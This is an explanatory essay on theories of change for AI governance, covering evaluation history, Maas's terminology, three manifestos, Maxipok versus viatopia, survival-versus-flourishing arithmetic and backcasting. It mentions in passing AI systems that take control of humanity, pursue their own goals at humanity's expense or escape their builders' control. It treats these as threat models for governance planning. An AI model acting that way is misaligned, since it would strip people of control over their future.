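# Theories of change for the long-term future of AI: how to specify a route to a good outcome, and how to judge it

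## What a theory of change is, and who uses one for AI

A theory of change is an account of how present actions would lead, step by step, to a stated long-term outcome, with the assumption behind each step. Charities, foundations and development agencies use them to plan programmes and to check afterwards whether the programmes worked. Researchers have since adopted the idea in AI governance, the study and shaping of the laws, norms and institutions that affect how people build and use AI. They apply it to large, distant outcomes, such as humanity surviving the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) or no small group using superintelligence to take power permanently. People who want the same outcome often disagree about what to do now.

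### The parts, in one short chain

Suppose a small policy institute wants governments to require companies to test their most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before release. It might write out its route like this.

| Step | Kind of step | Assumption behind the arrow to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers study how to test models | Activity | They can learn something useful that officials do not already know |
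| The institute publishes a report | Output | A minister's adviser has time for it, trusts the institute, and gets it before the ministry settles its plans |
| The adviser reads the report and takes up its proposal | Intermediate outcome | The minister listens to the adviser and has the legal power and the votes to act |
| The government adopts a testing rule | Intermediate outcome | The tests detect the danger, companies comply, and risky work does not simply move abroad |
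| The risk of an AI catastrophe falls | Long-term outcome | |

An activity is what the institute does and an output is what it produces, so it largely controls both. An outcome is a change in the outside world, and it depends on other people.

A precondition is an outcome that has to be in place before a later one can follow. In *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, a guide for neighbourhood projects from the American non-profit Aspen Institute, Anderson tells planners to map all the preconditions of their goal before they think about activities, and to keep only those that are each necessary and together sufficient. The invented chain is not sufficient, because it leaves out the staff and access needed to run the tests and the power to stop a release when a model fails. Strict necessity is harder to satisfy, because companies might adopt the same tests without a rule, or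 a foreign government might impose them. A planner in this field can therefore usually claim only that a step raises the chance of the next one.

The assumptions in a theory of change deserve the most scrutiny. Anderson describes a neighbourhood group that wanted owners to bring every property up to the legal standard, and planned to send them the regulations and hold workshops. The group had assumed that owners broke the rules out of ignorance. But landlords may need the threat of a fine, and some homeowners may be unable to pay for repairs. The invented institute makes the same assumption about the minister when it writes a report. If the minister already understands the danger but fears the industry more, better information will not change what the minister does.

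A chain can also fail after the government has acted. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's review of the field's vocabulary for the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still did less and less to keep computing power from American adversaries.

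Anderson also asks for an indicator for every outcome, with a number and a time period. In the guide's worked example, a job programme for survivors of domestic violence, the threshold is that 90% of graduates stay in a job for at least six months and earn at least $12 an hour. The institute can find out whether the adviser read the report and whether the rule passed. It has no similar indicator for the fall in risk, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a rule prevented.

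### From neighbourhood programmes to AI

Evaluators drew causal chains long before they called them theories of change. *TOC Origins*, a history on a website that the Aspen Institute's Roundtable on Community Change helped to set up, traces the practice back to the late 1950s. One widely used tool was the logical framework, or logframe, a chart that runs from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes. By the 1990s American foundations were paying for "comprehensive community initiatives", which worked on a poor neighbourhood's social services, health care, schools and economy together. Evaluators struggled to tell whether these initiatives did any good.

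Carol Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), argued that every social programme rests on some theory of how and why it will work, whether or not anyone has stated it. She argued that evaluators should set out each step of that theory and then check which steps happen as expected. Her example was job training for disadvantaged young people, for which she listed fifteen small steps from a course to steady employment. Young people have to hear of the course, sign up, attend and learn; jobs with adequate pay have to exist in the area; and employers have to hire the trainees, who then have to stay. Even in the best cases, Weiss wrote, employment among participants was only perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher than among non-participants. A rival theory is that the economy offers too few decent entry-level jobs, in which case training does not address the cause of the problem.

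Weiss then read the community initiatives' documents in the same way. One assumption she found was that about half a million dollars a year could make a significant difference to a neighbourhood, although the federal War on Poverty had spent far more.

Connell and Kubisch, two evaluators who worked with these initiatives, set three tests for a good theory of change in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach* (1998). It should be plausible (evidence and common sense suggest that the activities would lead to the outcomes), doable (the money, people and political support will be available) and testable (an evaluator could track its progress). They also reported that stakeholders have trouble specifying the steps between their first activities, which they know, and the long-term outcomes, which they agree on fairly easily because these tend to be too broad for anyone to oppose. When evaluators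 asked what an initiative would be doing in its fifth year, a common answer was "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you."

Funders adopted the method, though some of their colleagues objected. Paul Brest, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, a large American grant-maker, defended it in *The Power of Theories of Change* (2010). He argued that results are often hard to measure, so a funder must sometimes rely on the soundness of the theory to predict them. Sean Stannard-Stockton, an adviser to philanthropists, had already argued that this approach works for static problems but fails for changing ones, where the lesson of the last attempt may not apply to the next. He thought funders should build good organisations instead.

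Brest conceded that groups working through advocacy and political mobilisation may see their circumstances change overnight, whereas a school can refine its methods over the years because next year's pupils are much like this year's. He thought funders should leave such groups free to experiment with different theories. Most AI policy work resembles advocacy in this respect, but it also has a difficulty that Brest's cases lacked. He expected a theory to begin as plausible, gather data, and eventually face something like a randomised trial, but nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence. Researchers can test single links, such as whether advisers read reports or companies obey testing rules, but not the whole chain before it matters.

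Britain's Department for International Development began working formally with theories of change in 2010, then commissioned a study of how others used them. For that study, *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development*, Vogel (2012) conducted 40 interviews with staff of 25 organisations. She found no single definition or set method, but people broadly agreed on what to discuss: the context, the long-term change and who benefits from it, the sequence of steps, and the assumptions. They also broadly agreed on recording the result in a diagram and a short narrative. Her contributors felt strongly that the method would become a "compliance exercise" if funders made it compulsory. Many people thought the logframe had already become one.

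AI governance came to the method later. *Advanced AI Governance*, Maas's 2023 literature review for LawAI, divided the field's research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies what various actors could do about it, and work that sets priorities and makes proposals. He found more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals. Elsewhere he remarked that the field had often done too little to work out what a "beneficial" outcome means. If he was right, AI governance lacked the easy agreement on goals that Connell and Kubisch could assume.

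### Four terms that overlap

Maas's review lists five terms that researchers use for the connection between an immediate proposal and the eventual goal. BlueDot's *The Proposal Landscape*, a unit of an AI governance course, also groups such terms, putting readings on "strategic visions" and on a "theory of victory" under the heading "Visions of Victory". The example of the invented institute helps to distinguish the main terms.

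The institute's theory of change covers the whole table, from the researchers' work to the fall in risk. A *theory of impact* is narrower: it describes how one piece of work would affect a decision. The institute's theory of impact runs from the report to the government's adoption of the rule. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed a model of how research affects decisions.

A *theory of victory* describes a secure end state for AI and a strategy for reaching it. The end state is usually some form of existential security, in which the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin is negligible and stays that way. The institute has no theory of victory. Its rule might lower the risk for a few years without bringing the world any closer to a secure end state. The counterpart of a theory of victory is a threat model, which describes a catastrophe and the events leading up to it. *Scenario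 planning for AI x-risk* recommends judging strategies against both.

A *strategic vision* is broader and looser. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the term for a high-level view of how to get through the transition to a world with powerful AI. In this scheme, a person's views on disputed facts, such as how fast AI will progress, help determine their vision, which informs their policy aims. For instance, someone who hopes to preserve an international balance of power will see less value in widening America's lead over China. Maas's "strategic approach" is broader still. It combines shared assumptions about technology and politics with a theory of victory, a view of history and its analogies, and a set of intermediate goals.

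He also names the parts of a route that depends on other people's decisions. A *key actor* is one whose decisions will significantly shape how AI turns out. A *lever* is a tool that a key actor can use, a *pathway* is a means by which outsiders can influence a key actor, and an *asset* is a resource the outsiders bring to the attempt. In the invented case, the government is the key actor, its rule-making power is the lever, advising the minister is the pathway, and the report is an asset. The vocabulary is heavy, but it makes two common faults easier to spot. An institute can have an excellent asset but no pathway, or it can have a pathway to someone with no lever over the danger.

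### Clarity, consensus and coherence

Different groups may have different theories of change, and these may conflict. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Maas listed fifteen positions that people hold or could hold on the long-term governance of AI, the last being a placeholder for any he had missed. He distinguished three things that the field might want. *Strategic clarity* means having a grounded theory of change, with a model of the technology and the policy world detailed enough to yield a road map for action. *Strategic consensus* means that almost everyone shares the same road map. *Strategic coherence* is a weaker goal, which requires only that the efforts of different groups do not badly interfere with one another.

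Two groups can each have a clear theory of change, and know what to do next, yet disagree about which route to take. One may have a detailed case for backing a single careful developer in the race to build advanced AI, while the other has an equally detailed case for a joint programme among rivals. They may also damage each other's work, since a community that has sided with one developer will find it harder to bring all of them together. Maas gives another example, in which some strategies call for speaking openly to policymakers about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do), while supporters of other strategies would rather avoid the subject.

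People can also agree, in the everyday sense, without clarity. Everyone in a field may accept that AI should be safe and have no idea what follows. Maas's stricter notion of consensus rules this out because it requires people to share a working road map. Even that would not guarantee coherence, since two groups with identical models can bring rival bills to the same adviser and give the minister a reason to wait. Coherence requires neither clarity nor agreement. A team that secures a company's computers and a team that trains civil servants can ignore each other's reasoning without doing any harm.

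Weiss had imagined a small-scale example of this danger. A preschool teacher believes in unconditional affection, but the teacher's supervisor requires children to show they know their numbers and colours before they receive approval. Their efforts tend to cancel out, and neither may realise that they hold different theories.

Maas left open whether the field needs consensus. He suggested that a portfolio of views might serve it better, provided that each view is clear and the resulting actions are minimally coherent. One reader of his list wanted to drop the talk of perspectives, arguing that most of them are just ways to make the future go better and that people should pursue more or less all of them. Maas accepted much of this, but only because so much is still uncertain. He answered that once people assign probabilities to particular futures, some of these efforts become poor uses of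 resources, and some will still conflict with others.

### Who is involved

Scholars in futures studies develop methods for thinking about possible and desirable futures. One method, backcasting, starts from a desired future and works backward to what must happen first. These scholars developed most of their methods for subjects other than AI.

Longtermist researchers and funders hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and many of them work on AI because they think it could cut that future short or determine its course. The longtermist philosopher William MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state of society from which people could reach very good futures.

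AI forecasters estimate when systems will gain particular abilities, and some write scenarios, which describe future events in sequence. The dates they estimate matter to everyone else's plans, because a treaty that takes twenty years to negotiate would do little about a danger that arrives in five.

AI companies build the systems, so most other people's theories of change depend at some point on what those companies decide. Some of the companies also have their own theory of change, in which a careful company does more good at the front of the field than by staying out of it.

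Critics who put present harms first want governments to deal with the discrimination, surveillance and concentration of economic power that AI already brings, and many see talk of superintelligence as a distraction. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) makes the related argument that narratives about AI carry assumptions about risk, and that policymakers who absorb one may stop considering other ways to govern the technology.

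## Choosing the outcome to aim for

Much writing about AI recommends a policy without stating the outcome that the policy should bring about. A reader can usually reconstruct the writer's theory of change by filling in five fields:

- Outcome: the state of the world that the writer wants to reach or prevent.
- Actor: who has to act.
- Lever: that actor's tool, such as a law, a budget or a refusal to build something.
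- Mechanism: the reason why using the lever should produce the outcome.
- Evidence: whatever the writer offers to show that the mechanism works.

It helps to mark which entries come from the text and which the reader had to guess, because a sympathetic reader easily fills in a mechanism the writer never gave, and a hostile reader fills in a bad one.

### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, compares three texts of this kind. It uses Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a group's shared vision of a desirable future that institutions reinforce and that depends on advances in science and technology. The paper uses *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to represent people who fear that AI could end humanity. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents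 accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of AI's present harms.

They asked what future each text describes, which social groups gain or lose in it, what role science and technology play, and how much room people have to change course. Their findings fit the five fields as follows.

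| Field | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Humanity survives and keeps control | Intelligence, energy and wealth grow until scarcity ends | Technology serves marginalised communities, and power is more equal |
| Actor | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and engineers | Researchers and the communities they work with |
| Lever | An international halt or strict limits, with an "off switch" | Free markets with little regulation | Shared control of research, and refusal to build harmful systems |
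| Mechanism | Nobody builds a system that would pursue its own goals at humanity's expense | Markets find the technologies that solve material problems, and growth benefits everyone | The people whom a system would affect help decide what researchers build |
| Evidence in the passages quoted | An argument from incentives: goal-directed AI is profitable, and leading companies are trying to build it | Statements of belief about markets and growth | Principles for conducting research |

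Each of these routes is weakest at a different step. MIRI needs rival governments to agree, and the quoted passages explain why they should agree but not how anyone would persuade them. Andreessen's route leads more directly to creating wealth than to sharing it with people who own none of the machines. DAIR can decline to build a system, but a company may build it instead.

Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that all three texts are deterministic, since each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This seems too strong, because anyone with a theory of change believes that things will go worse without some action, and that belief is a conditional forecast, not fatalism. The study's more useful finding is that each text presents its remedy as the only one. Oldenburg and Papyshev also found similar assumptions in government policy, such as the fixed risk categories of the European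 Union's AI Act, but they did not try to show how the ideas reached officials. Because the study covers only one text per camp, it is better evidence about those three documents than about the movements behind them.

### Four kinds of target

MIRI's text mainly describes an outcome to prevent, while Andreessen and DAIR describe outcomes to bring about. Long-term planners face a similar choice, and most of their targets fall into four groups.

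Some planners specify an ideal society and judge each step by whether it leads there. Philosophers have offered such designs since Plato's *Republic*, and rival ideals already exist for the world after superintelligence. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes two of them. The view Moorhouse calls "humanity forever" holds that a great future keeps recognisably human values, and that a future in which AI successors make the decisions might seem empty even if nothing in it were morally offensive. The opposing view is that a great future has to differ radically from humanity today, perhaps even in what kind of beings live there. Moorhouse counts Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" as one version of this second view.

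Others aim for existential security and leave the design of the good society to later generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a closely related rule, Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe need not kill anyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay by MacAskill and Guive Assadi for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, gives the example of an AI that takes control and keeps humans alive much as humans keep giant pandas. Bostrom suggested that the rule is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. This might be the case if any sufficiently good civilisation gradually moved toward the best course.

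MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures divide so neatly, and they offer a counterexample. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would make all future civilisation 5% less valuable because it would be more authoritarian and less diverse. If an undamaged future is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. A planner following Maxipok would still accept it. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about this argument, replied that Maxipok is a heuristic and so cannot be false, and quoted Bostrom calling it "a rule of thumb" at best. That is a fair account of Bostrom's position, but a planner who adopts the rule still needs to know when not to follow it.

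MacAskill proposed a third kind of target, viatopia, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). Viatopia is a halfway stage in which a society has not reached a near-best future, and may not know what one would look like, but is on course for one. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people would work out what the most flourishing society would be. A long reflection is one form viatopia could take.

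MacAskill described viatopia by adapting John Rawls's concept of "primary goods", the things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might have primary goods too, and MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He added conditions that would help a society steer toward a good outcome: many futures remain possible, people are able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments tend to win, and nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

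Finally, some people reject aiming for any end state and want to solve the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill attributes this approach to Karl Popper, who called it "piecemeal engineering", and to the futurist Kevin Kelly, who later called it "protopianism". The "pragmatic governance" that Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend for AI is similar. They want governments to test policies in small pilots, record the harms that AI systems cause, and revise the rules based on the results. The public would help decide which effects count as harms.

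### Ideal aims against piecemeal ones

MacAskill argues against aiming for a specified ideal society because people in every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants found obvious mistakes in it. He expects our descendants to find such mistakes in today's designs too.

The argument assumes that later generations judge better, but MacAskill does not take this for granted. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's “Better Futures”*, reports that MacAskill and Moorhouse think modern values may depend a good deal on accidents such as who won the Second World War. If so, a descendant's disgust is weaker evidence that the design was wrong, though still a good reason not to impose one design on everybody. Charbel-Raphael, replying to MacAskill on a forum, suggested trying ideals in small and medium-sized communities, alongside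 a budget for urgent problems and viatopia as a shared direction. If one of these experiments failed, the rest of the world would remain intact.

MacAskill argues against piecemeal improvement on the grounds that superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to rank them. For example, they might speed AI up to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to gain wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. Someone who looks only for the most urgent problem either can't decide between these options or may choose the quick benefit even if it makes the long-term outcome worse.

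The best reply came from Rafael, a commenter in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, who compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters and suggested improving the ship rather than searching for one small island. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think humanity will probably miss the best futures. Rafael concluded that people who aim for the island will probably miss it too, but that improving the ship will at least make life better on the way.

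Moorhouse conceded that the strategy with the highest chance of a great future could be a terrible one, such as centralising power and hoping that whoever holds it chooses well. He defended the weaker claim that it is generally worth asking whether an action makes great futures more likely. He also hoped that both approaches would lead to much the same actions, since concentrated power looks bad under either. Rafael replied, citing Gerald Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best possible society. In those cases the planner has to choose between the two, and MacAskill's question about the speed of AI may be one of them.

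Piecemeal methods also depend on surviving mistakes. Oldenburg and Papyshev point to the American nuclear regulator, which revised its rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima and also modelled accidents that had not happened. They concede that a catastrophic AI failure might leave no second chance, and they leave open whether the comparison with nuclear regulation holds. This is the most serious gap in their proposal, because a government that learns only from observed harm cannot learn from a harm that ends its ability to act.

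### The arithmetic of survival and flourishing

The choice between existential security and viatopia depends partly on how much value is missing from a future in which humanity merely survives. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and that the futures in which it survives are worth, on average, 10% of the best feasible future.

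If the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, where 1 is the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. MacAskill gives the same figures. He adds that raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk to survival, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10. Gaining the remaining 0.18 requires solving both problems.

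Let S be the chance of survival and F the average value of surviving futures. The ratio between the two losses is

S(1 − F) ÷ (1 − S)F,

which is the odds of survival, S/(1 − S), divided by F/(1 − F). With MacAskill's numbers that is 4 divided by 1/9, or 36. Mediocrity is the larger loss whenever F is lower than S. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement that MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, reports a ratio of 9,801 for S = 99% and F = 1%, but only 1.9 for S = 65% and F = 50%. Someone who expects even odds of survival and thinks survivors would achieve 90% of what is possible gets 1/9, so for that person survival is nine times the larger problem.

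The forum post *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* extends MacAskill's argument to much higher risks of extinction. Under the formula, this works only if F is lower than the chance of survival. If that chance is 10%, the losses from extinction and mediocrity are equal when F is 10%, and the loss from mediocrity is 11 times the loss from extinction when F is 1%.

The 10% figure therefore largely determines the conclusion, but nobody has measured it. It depends heavily on what counts as the best feasible future. Forethought's model defines this as the future at the 99.99th percentile of a person's own probability distribution over value, so a person who gives even a small chance to astronomically good futures may have to score an excellent but ordinary future close to zero.

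MacAskill and Assadi describe an excellent ordinary future called "common-sense utopia". At any time, a hundred billion people are alive, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, and Earth has been restored as a natural paradise. If the value of a future has a low ceiling, this society may already be close to it, and F could be high. They admit in Forethought's essay that, intuitively, no future is so good that one should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That intuition supports some ceiling on value, but in expected-value terms the ceiling could still be up to a thousand times the value of common-sense utopia.

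Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, defends the low figure by arguing that most plausible moral views are "fussy" about what counts as near-best. One of its arguments, in Brobin's summary, is that the value of a future may be the product of many factors. If ten factors each reach 90% of their maximum, the future then has only 35% of the maximum value. But this result depends on multiplying the factors, and adding them instead gives 90%.

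The model also assumes that every failed future has a value of about zero and that F is positive. Some participants in *Discussion Thread*, a forum debate about whether to work on survival or on the quality of surviving futures, were unsure whether survival is good. One worried that people might treat digital minds as they now treat livestock. If F were negative, reducing the risk of extinction would make the expected future worse.

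S and F may not be independent either. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, while a badly run one has an F of 1% and a 38% risk. A planner who learns that an intervention has prevented a catastrophe should be 95% confident that the world is badly run. This lowers the expected value of the rescued future from 10% to 1.9%, so the rescue was worth about a fifth of what the planner had thought.

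None of this shows how much good an extra researcher or million dollars would do. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two considerations roughly cancel. MacAskill calls the difficulty of making progress on flourishing the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two problems are roughly similar in priority. The factor of 36 might suggest a much stronger claim, but the evidence doesn't support one.

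### Putting the targets to the test

A target is more useful if people can tell when they have reached it. The research group Convergence Analysis has proposed general criteria for an end state, but a planner also needs observable signs of success. A detailed ideal is easy to check for, because its author has said what it contains. Piecemeal improvement has no end point, although work on each separate problem does. Existential security is much harder to observe. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.1% a year, humanity would still have about a 90% chance of getting through a century without one, so surviving a century would be little evidence that the risk was zero rather than 0.1%.

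Viatopia is only partly observable. Economists can measure abundance and historians can count wars, but nobody can confirm that a society is on track for a near-best future without some idea of what such a future is. MacAskill responds with an analogy to lost travellers, who know to move to higher ground and look around even when they do not know their destination. The analogy works as long as moving to higher ground does not limit which destinations they can reach.

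As a guide to present choices, existential security has the advantage of ranking options by one quantity, even if nobody can estimate that quantity well. Viatopia gives less guidance than MacAskill's criticism of piecemeal methods suggests. His list includes both material abundance and very low catastrophic risk, but it doesn't weight them, and speeding up AI might increase abundance while also raising the risk. Keeping options open generally favours delay, because people can still develop a cure later but may be unable to undo lock-in, the point at which some feature of society becomes very hard to change for a very long time. However, it provides no way to decide how much delay is worth how many deaths from disease.

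People who agree on the outcome to aim for can still disagree about how to reach it, because they have different expectations of what AI will be able to do. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, two participants who both wanted to improve the long-term future disagreed about when to pause AI development. One preferred an international pause in two years to one now, because AI would by then be able to help with the problems the pause was meant to address, and the pause might do ten times as much good. The other replied that a pause now could make a later one more likely, and that AI might stay worse at philosophy and long-range strategy than at science or persuasion.

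Every target has opponents. Supporters of "humanity forever" and supporters of worthy successors would object to each other's goals. Existential security will alarm people who expect it to require a world government, and accelerationists such as Andreessen will see the necessary regulation as the real threat. People who fear an irreversible AI catastrophe object to piecemeal learning because the lessons may come too late. Even viatopia, which seems less contentious, has drawn objections. One reader told Forethought that there is no "we" able to hold the discussion it calls for, and that expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian. Another wanted society to keep its options open forever, in case it settled on a vision that only seemed excellent.

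The lack of a "we" leads to a broader objection. People agree more on what to avoid than on what to seek, so planners should only specify the disasters to avoid. Forethought's own figures give this objection some support. The American government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to reduce by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. MacAskill and Trammell see no comparable demand for goals such as putting the resources of other solar systems to their best use.

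But people agree less about disasters than they seem to. MIRI wants to avoid extinction, Andreessen wants to avoid stagnation and regulation, and DAIR wants to avoid technology that entrenches inequality. Almost everyone wants to avoid dying, but they disagree about what is likely to kill them and what they would give up to prevent it. People also agree to some extent on positive aims if the aims are general enough, as Connell and Kubisch found with neighbourhood initiatives. In Brobin's account of the series, much present moral agreement is about things people value as means to something else. MacAskill's societal primary goods are largely of this kind, so people with very different ideals could work toward them together for a while. They would have to face their differences once they were rich and safe enough to pursue their final aims directly.

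## Working backward from the outcome to present action

Planners who backcast start from a chosen outcome and work backward to present action. They can also reason forward, starting from present opportunities, such as a vacant advisory post or a bill before parliament, and asking what good each could do.

### Robinson's procedure

Backcasting came out of a dispute about energy. Forecasters in the 1970s extended past trends and predicted rapidly growing consumption, which seemed to require many more large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants. Wilson et al. recount in *Integrated Backcasting* that after the oil shocks of that decade, researchers such as Amory Lovins started instead from a future they wanted and analysed how feasible it was.

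The Canadian researcher John Robinson gave the method its name. In *Energy backcasting* (1982) he proposed that analysts set policy goals and then determine how a country could meet them. By the time of *Futures under glass* (1990) he was recommending it for environmental and development problems too, over periods of 20 to 100 years. His procedure has six steps:

1. Determine the objectives of the study.
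2. Specify the goals, constraints and targets that the future state has to satisfy.
3. Describe the present system.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning conditions that the plan takes as given, such as population growth.
5. Build the scenario: a picture of the future state and a path that connects it with the present.
6. Analyse the scenario's impacts on society and the environment.

A shorter version suits problems that nobody can model in numbers. The planner fixes the end state, lists its preconditions, and asks what each one requires, until they reach something that an identifiable actor can do now. This version skips the description of the present, so the planner may not notice that a precondition already holds. It also leaves out the impact analysis, which might have shown that the end state is worse than it looked.

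The stopping rule matters because without it, a chain of preconditions can run on through things that "must happen" but have no one to do them. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) describes a variant that guards against this with a "what-how-who" analysis, in which planners settle what has to change, how it could change, and who would change it.

*Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) backcasts for Denmark's Region of Zealand, which contains 17 municipalities, from the goal of running entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. The region needed 96 petajoules in 2008 and would need 187 in 2050 without new measures. Local renewable sources could supply only 129, but efficiency and savings could reduce demand to 75. The full method thus showed that saving energy was a precondition of the goal, which planning only the next wind turbine would not have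 shown.

The same study also has a gap on the "who" question. Damsø and colleagues acknowledged that the region has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan. The study's figures suggest that the resources are sufficient, but they are not evidence that any of these bodies will act.

### Where each direction fails

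Forward reasoning is enough when the available opportunities add up to the outcome. In Höjer's version of backcasting, which Kishita and colleagues also describe, planners check whether the goal seems reachable without structural change. If it does, ordinary planning is enough. Forward reasoning fails when every available step is an improvement but all the steps together still fall short of the outcome, as they would in Zealand if the region built turbines and let demand double. Planners who reason forward also tend to favour whatever they already have, such as good contacts in a ministry with no power over the danger.

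Backward reasoning can fail when planners start from a poor picture of the future. In a guide, New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) tells planners to identify a range of potential futures first, because otherwise the desired future may be a simple projection of today. Backward reasoning can also fail when planners treat every precondition in the chain as necessary, even though the outcome might come about by a different route.

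Backcasts can also become outdated. Robinson's horizon of 20 to 100 years suits power stations and buildings, which change slowly and rely on physics that engineers understand. Someone planning for superintelligence may have much less time, and does not know what AI systems will be able to do at each stage of the plan. A chain of steps that looks sound now may depend on a weakness in AI systems that disappears within a year.

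These faults are a reason to plan forward as well as backward. Explorative scenarios start from the present and describe what *can* happen. A backcast describes how people could reach a target, so even a convincing one is no evidence that its future is likely. According to Kok et al. (2011), backcasting researchers in particular have tried to combine the two. A planner can use forward scenarios to test whether a chain of steps worked out backward would survive a surprise, and use the chain to decide which present opportunities are worth taking. Some of those opportunities expire, and *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, stresses that a backcast identifies near-term decisions, for example on the power grid, that keep a long-term goal within reach.

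### An AI example, three levels down

In this example, the desired outcome is that no government or company can secretly build superintelligence. This would not ensure safety, because someone could still build it openly. But rivals who might otherwise agree to hold back would have little reason to do so if either could cheat undetected. The table works backward from this outcome through an invented chain of steps, with each row a precondition of the row above it.

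| Level | What has to be true | Who could bring it about | Why they would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders would detect a hidden project in time to stop it | An international inspectorate | **No actor:** no such body has the authority |
| 2 | Governments admit inspectors to all large data centres, including military ones | The governments of the leading AI powers | **No sufficient motive:** each would rather inspect than be inspected |
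| 3 | Inspectors can recognise a large training run without learning the owner's secrets | Researchers and a data-centre operator | Researchers want the result, and the operator wants workable rules |
| This year | A trial shows how often one method succeeds | A university team and one cloud company | As above |

In the trial, the company's staff would hide a training run among ordinary computing jobs on part of one site. The researchers would see only electricity use and network traffic, try to find the run, and publish how often they found it and how often they raised a false alarm. Both parties could start now, so the chain can stop there. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical side of AI governance, supports this general kind of work. It calls for targeted research on open problems concerning data, computing power, models and deployment, and for more technical expertise inside governing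 institutions. Those institutions would also need people who can carry out inspections.

The chain breaks at level 2 because governments lack a motive for mutual inspection. This is also the main reason level 1 has no inspectorate, since governments could create one if they wanted to. A successful trial would remove one reason to refuse inspection, the fear of espionage, but a government might also refuse in order to keep the option of cheating. Companies can't fill the gap by inspecting themselves. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, concluded that governance below the national level reduces some risks but is insufficient when the individual rewards of harmful conduct are high enough. The planner therefore needs a second branch that starts by asking what would make a government want mutual inspection. Perhaps its officials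 would have to believe that a rival's secret project could escape the rival's control and endanger everyone. That would lead to a different task from the trial, for different people.

The table leaves out other conditions that must hold alongside level 1. Somebody must be willing and able to stop a project that inspectors find. Building superintelligence must also continue to require equipment too large to hide, which may not last, because better algorithms get more out of the same computer. One forum commenter guessed that controls on data centres alone might be enough for 10 or 20 years, after which governments might have to control personal computers too. If so, even the best possible inspection method would secure the outcome only temporarily.

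### Convergence Analysis's theories of victory

Convergence Analysis, which borrowed the term "theory of victory" from military thinking, wants AI governance to begin from a permanent end state. Its main argument is that building toward one secure state might be easier than blocking each possible AI catastrophe separately. Similarly, beginners at chess can learn one sound arrangement of pieces that avoids most opening traps instead of memorising every trap.

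The end state must provide existential security from AI. Convergence Analysis argues that managing a moderate risk for ever would not be enough, because any constant risk of catastrophe eventually leads to one. The end state must also keep humanity's options open, so that people do not lock in a dystopia, or even a mediocre future, while making themselves safe.

Its own numerical standard, an "expected time to failure" of several hundreds or thousands of years, is less strict than this suggests. If the risk is constant, an expected time of 300 years implies about a 28% chance of failure in the first century, which few people would call negligible. The lower end of the range makes sense only if humanity uses the first decades to reduce the risk further.

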